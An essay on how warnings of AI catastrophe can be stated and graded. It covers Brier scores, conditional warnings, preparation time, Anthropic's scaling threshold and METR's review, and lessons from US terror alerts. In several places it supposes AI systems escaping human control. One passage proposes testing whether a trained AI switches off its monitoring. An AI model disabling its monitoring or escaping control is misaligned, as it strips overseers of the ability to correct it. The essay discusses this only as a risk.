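Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single yes-or-no event, it is:

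(p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 90% forecast scores 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.65 by saying 90% to alarm people, and 0.20 by saying 0% to sound calm.

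The Brier score is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a disaster every year for ten years, another gives 1%, and the disaster happens once. The first forecaster was much closer to the truth, but their average scores barely differ, at 0.090 and 0.098. People who warn of an AI catastrophe therefore have another reason to forecast the steps towards it as well, such as how much of its own research a company will have automated by the end of each quarter.

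### A warning with a condition

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names a condition instead of a date. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, it will kill everyone on Earth. A government that believed them would know what to prevent without knowing when it might happen. If nobody has built a superintelligence by the end of 2027, that will not disprove their claim.

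Their warning would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence in this way and people survived. But the title gives no time limit, so if people were still alive a year later, a defender could say that the AI was waiting to act. Adding a limit, such as five years, would make the claim easier to test.

Even then, the only decisive test would be extremely dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* wrote that finding out this way is "like pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded". The French traffic service can issue conditional warnings every summer and learn from what happens when drivers ignore them, but nobody can learn that way from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

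Researchers can test smaller conditional claims that support the larger claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, they could predict that if they train an AI to pursue a goal and then give it a chance to switch off its monitoring, it will do so in at least one trial in ten. If many models never did this across many trials, that would be a reason to doubt part of the argument, but it would not settle whether a far more capable system would behave the same way.

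A conditional warning also doesn't convey how urgent the problem is. A politician could agree with the book's title and still do nothing, believing that nobody is about to build a superintelligence. Readers may also overlook the condition. El Louadi, for example, took the book to predict disaster within a decade. One misreading is weak evidence about readers in general, but El Louadi was writing an academic article about the subject.

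### How long it takes to prepare

Stuart Russell's argument for starting early depends on only a rough idea of when the danger will arrive. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he asked readers to imagine a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that people would start an emergency project immediately rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

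Russell was replying to Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He argued that companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable, with little thought for what would happen if they succeeded.

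If people knew when the danger would arrive and how long they needed to prepare, they could work out the latest safe time to start. When these are uncertain, the important quantity is the chance that the danger will arrive before people are ready. The imaginary forecaster in the first section put 20% on AGI arriving in 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and 8% on 2030. If preparation takes three years and starts in January 2027, there is a 45% chance that AGI will arrive first. Starting a year later raises the chance to 53%.

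The case for a three-year project is nearly as strong after a year without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the same forecaster should give a 41% chance that it will arrive in the next three years, down from 45% a year earlier.

Evidence that preparation would take only months, or that the danger was many decades away, would count heavily against starting now. Evidence that preparation would be short is hard to find because, as Russell points out, nobody knows how long the work will take, so a supporter can always say that it might take longer. The argument would be easier to test if its supporters listed the tasks and estimated the time for each.

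Critics can also object that early work may be wasted. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, but safety researchers in 2019 did not know what the AI systems of 2026 would look like. Late starters can save money by borrowing tools from people who started earlier, as Quiggin's account of the year 2000 problem illustrates, but only if somebody does start early.

Russell's asteroid analogy is easy to understand, but people may still misapply it to AI. Krueger's listeners still assume that he expects dangerous AI very soon. A long project may also need a different tone. *Consider chilling out in 2028* argues that frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house, but not if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, because they would be exhausted long before they got out. It draws on personal experience of burnout among people worried about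 AI, not on a study of audiences.

### Probabilities for several years

Forecasters can spread their estimate over many years and promise to revise it on fixed dates. Lifland and colleagues already do something similar in their roughly quarterly updates. If forecasters give a 20% chance by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2029 and 70% by the end of 2040, people can grade the forecast on three dates. A fixed schedule also makes it harder for forecasters to publish revisions only when the news is exciting, or to stop publishing after a mistake.

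When a forecast is revised regularly, people may not notice that the predicted date never gets closer. The LessWrong post compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. It predicts that in 2028 people will say AGI is taking a little longer than expected but is still just around the corner. Each revision might look reasonable on its own, so people need to check the whole series. If someone says every year for 20 years that there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years, and it never comes, their forecasts implied only about a 6% chance of going that long without it.

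The event being predicted also has to stay the same. A commenter on the post noted that the prediction for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was January 2027. According to the commenter, AI safety advocates mostly cited this as evidence that experts expected human-level AI within a few years, without mentioning the gap between weakly general and human-level AI. A reader who compared that date with a later forecast for AGI might think forecasters had changed their minds when they had answered a different question.

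The post's author doubted that most people can make sensible use of a figure like 10%, and expected them either to dismiss it as small or to treat the disaster as certain because it would be so serious. The experiments described earlier are more encouraging, since people took account of stated probabilities when deciding how much to pay for protection. But they had the number in front of them, whereas most residents near Parkfield could not accurately recall the probability in the official forecast.

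A story is also easier to remember than a list of probabilities. One commenter, who thought media coverage favoured very early dates, offered to help write scenarios like *AI 2027* for later years. Publishing stories set in 2027, 2032 and 2040 together, each with its probability, would make it harder to mistake any one of them for the whole forecast, though journalists could still report only the most frightening one.

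### A threshold instead of a date

A company or government can promise to act when AI reaches a certain ability, whenever that happens. Such a promise doesn't become a false alarm if progress stalls, and it takes effect earlier if progress is faster than expected. This mattered in 2026, when AI sped up research at Anthropic sooner than Lifland and colleagues had expected.

Anthropic has such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy's two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI's abilities to improve as much in one year as they previously did in two. This second way also requires that AI is plausibly responsible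 for a substantial part of the speedup and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes this doubling or expects it. Including expectations makes sense because by the time tests show that new models are improving faster, the faster research that produced them has already happened. A company that waited for the test results could be months too late. On 26 October 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

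On 10 November, Anthropic announced in another version of the filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

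Outsiders had found the threshold hard to apply even to past models. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. That is too close to the threshold to give a clear answer, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it in July.

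Like a tornado warning, a threshold can produce a false alarm, if a company declares it met and the expected acceleration never comes, or a miss, if AI escapes human control before anyone declares it met. Anthropic based its decision on expectations, which made it a forecast, but has not said which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or by when. It also had METR leave its forecasts for future models out of the public report, so nobody outside the company will be able to say on a particular day that its announcement was a mistake.

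A company that sets a threshold can also change it. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February and May 2026, and Cotra cites another from July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes. The person who led work on the new policy wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. They accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

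Some revisions are sensible, because people learn more about what to measure. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing many of its changes. But someone who has never seen the old threshold can't tell whether a company met its original promise. The promise would be more credible if an outside body controlled the threshold, or at least had to approve changes to it.

The usefulness of a threshold depends on the action that follows. At this one, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, and do more security research and safety testing of its models. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. People who expected development to stop at the threshold until the company had solved the safety problem could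 feel misled, even if Anthropic did exactly what it had said.

### Alerts that expire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States tried warning people by announcing a level of risk. The Homeland Security Advisory System, introduced in March 2002, had five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. Federal agencies and local officials were supposed to spend a year working out what they would do at each level. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) reports that they were busy with more urgent problems and never did.

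The government also never said what evidence would justify each colour. From 2002 to mid-2007 the level never fell below yellow, and it rose to orange eight times. None of those alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. In one orange alert, in May 2003, the government listed possible targets including nuclear power plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges and banks, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID.

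In August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the terror alerts for political reasons. Shapiro and Cohen argue that the system had no way to regain lost confidence. As people trusted it less, journalists treated it less seriously, which reduced trust further. The government also could not point to a record of success, because neither an attack nor the absence of one could show that an "orange" alert had been wrong.

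A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found public indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence", as quoted in Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). But the colours had worked reasonably well for police, fire services and other institutions, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Unlike the public, those organisations had regular contact with the department and a fairly clear idea of what it expected from them.

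The task force was evenly split on whether to keep the colours. Its members agreed that there was no proper system for lowering the level once it had gone up. They suggested lowering it automatically or setting conditions for lowering it, and William Webster, one of the chairs, said that anyone who wanted to keep it high should have to justify that. They also wanted officials to explain to the country afterwards what had happened.

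By 2011 the US terrorism threat level had not changed for nearly five years, staying at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, told reporters that the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics", according to The Washington Times (2011). That April her department replaced it with alerts that describe a particular threat, tell people what to do and have an end date, as she wrote in *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011).

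Adding an end date to each alert solved only one problem. Four years after the new system began, Grossman's *The Problem of Warning* (2015) described it as "silent since its inception." Officials who must describe a specific threat may decide that they never know enough to do so. The department later began issuing bulletins about general dangers, such as violent extremism. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* reported on the seventh since January 2021, which replaced one that was about to expire. If officials renew every alert, people may notice little difference from a permanent yellow alert.

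Those who issue warnings can also face criticism for staying silent. In June 2025, after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, the Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned of a heightened threat for three months. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, the department had issued no alert by the second day. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) called the silence hard to justify. People who expect a warning may take its absence as a sign that they are safe.

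A scale for AI risk would also need to separate how likely an event is from how bad it would be. The colours combined the two for terrorist attacks, and the American Psychological Association recommended separating them when the government asked for comments in 2002. A 2% chance of losing control of AI and a 60% chance of a serious but limited accident might both be rated "orange", but they need different precautions. A government could also agree with AI companies in advance on what each level would require, as Shapiro and Cohen proposed for terrorism.

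### The same warning in five forms

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will soon automate AI research, become superintelligent and escape human control. The table shows five ways to express that fear, using invented figures, and what would count as evidence against each on 31 December 2027.

| Form | The warning | What would count against it on 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition** | "If a company builds a superintelligence with today's methods, it will lose control of it within six months." | A company built one by the end of June and still controls it. If nobody has built one, nothing counts against the warning. |
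| **Preparation time** | "Learning to control a superintelligence will take at least five years, and one could arrive sooner. Governments should fund the work now." | Researchers have already learned how to control one, or strong new evidence puts its arrival decades away. |
| **Range of years** | "The chance of superintelligence is 30% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 75% by the end of 2035. We will revise this every January." | No superintelligence exists. This counts mildly against the forecast, which scores 0.09 for 2027. |
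| **Threshold** | "Once an independent evaluator finds that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, there is a 60% chance of superintelligence within a year. Companies should then stop training more capable models." | The evaluator found a doubling in 2026, but no superintelligence has followed. A superintelligence that arrived without a doubling would also count against it. |
| **Expiring alert** | "From October to December 2027 there is a 5% chance that an AI will escape its developer's control. Companies should keep their strongest models off the internet." | No AI has escaped. This is very weak evidence against a 5% risk, but renewing the alert without new evidence would count against whoever issued it. |

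Suppose someone began equally confident in the forecaster and in a sceptic who gave a 1% chance. If no superintelligence exists and none of the other events in the table has happened, their confidence should now be about 41% in the range of years and about 49% in the expiring alert. Their confidence in the conditional warning and the argument from preparation time should barely have fallen, but it should not have risen either.

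If a company instead built a superintelligence in May 2027 and still controlled it at the end of the year, that would refute the conditional warning but make the 30% forecast look better than the sceptic's 1% for the same event. A forecaster who had said only that "AI will escape control by the end of 2027" would have been wrong, and people would not know whether the mistake was the timing or the fear of losing control.

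A forecaster could also combine these forms by publishing the conditional warning alongside probabilities for when someone will build a superintelligence. People could then judge the timing forecast as each year passed, without treating a late arrival as evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

### Before and after the date

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from mid-2025, proposes that people worried about AI decide in advance when they would reconsider. If the situation in January 2028 still felt basically the same, they would pause and seriously rethink their focus on doom. The post calls this a kind of stop-loss order, an instruction that an investor gives in advance to sell a share if its price falls too far. Agreeing to such a rule before losing money is easier than admitting a mistake afterwards.

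The proposal's author admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", which was a serious flaw. By December 2026, METR's findings about the pace of research already made it hard to say that nothing had changed. But in January 2028, someone who had expected human extinction and someone who had expected better chatbots could still disagree completely about whose prediction the test supported.

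Several commenters also thought 2028 was the wrong date. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would learn little from a quiet 2027. Another suggested reviewing the question in 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow by about 2030 unless AI had already transformed the world. A review date has to suit the forecast people actually made. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of November 2026 makes January 2028 a much fairer test of them than it was in 2025.

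The commenter who made the loaded-gun comparison named some observations that, before superintelligence arrived, would make them more optimistic. These included AI progress needing even more computing power than the current trend implied, and algorithms improving more slowly despite the wide use of AI that was good at programming. Naming them in advance was useful because later evidence could then count as good or bad news. METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was bad news by this standard.

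The post's author also foresaw that if *AI 2027* did not come true, supporters could say that its popularity had changed what happened, so everybody should carry on as before. The author asked them to work out beforehand what they would expect to see if its popularity had changed events.

Different readers may need different tests, depending on why they believe a forecast. One commenter suggested that if little has changed by 2028, people should calm down if they were frightened mainly because *AI 2027* and similar forecasts spread widely online. The failure would show that popularity is a poor guide to which forecasts to believe. Someone who had studied the technical arguments would have less reason to change their mind, unless the forecasts failed because one of those arguments was wrong.

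Once the date arrives, forecasters should publish a grade using the definitions and probabilities they gave at the start. Lifland and Kokotajlo have done this for 2025. Ideally, forecasters choose the publication date in advance and let a critic check the scoring. They also publish the grade whether it is good or bad, because a forecaster who grades only successful predictions will look accurate however many others fail.

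When a prediction fails, they should also explain which assumption was wrong and what else depended on it. If computing power grew more slowly than expected, the dates may need to move, but the argument about danger could still hold. If AI automated most research and progress did not speed up, much more of the argument would be in doubt. Saying only that AGI will take "a little longer" gives people no way to tell these cases apart.

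Forecasters should also keep the original label. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, somebody asked whether the *AI 2027* team had really thought events would move so quickly. One author replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." By then, this author had moved the date for a 50% chance back about a year, to the end of 2028. The author explained that the team had finished a draft in December 2024 and spent months editing it, so some of the team's views were already changing when readers first saw it. A note of when the team last updated its probabilities would have made that clear.

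*AI 2027* was presented as its authors' best guess, so they cannot fairly call it just a scenario if events do not follow it. Anyone who would claim credit in January 2028 for a successful prediction should accept losing credit if it fails.
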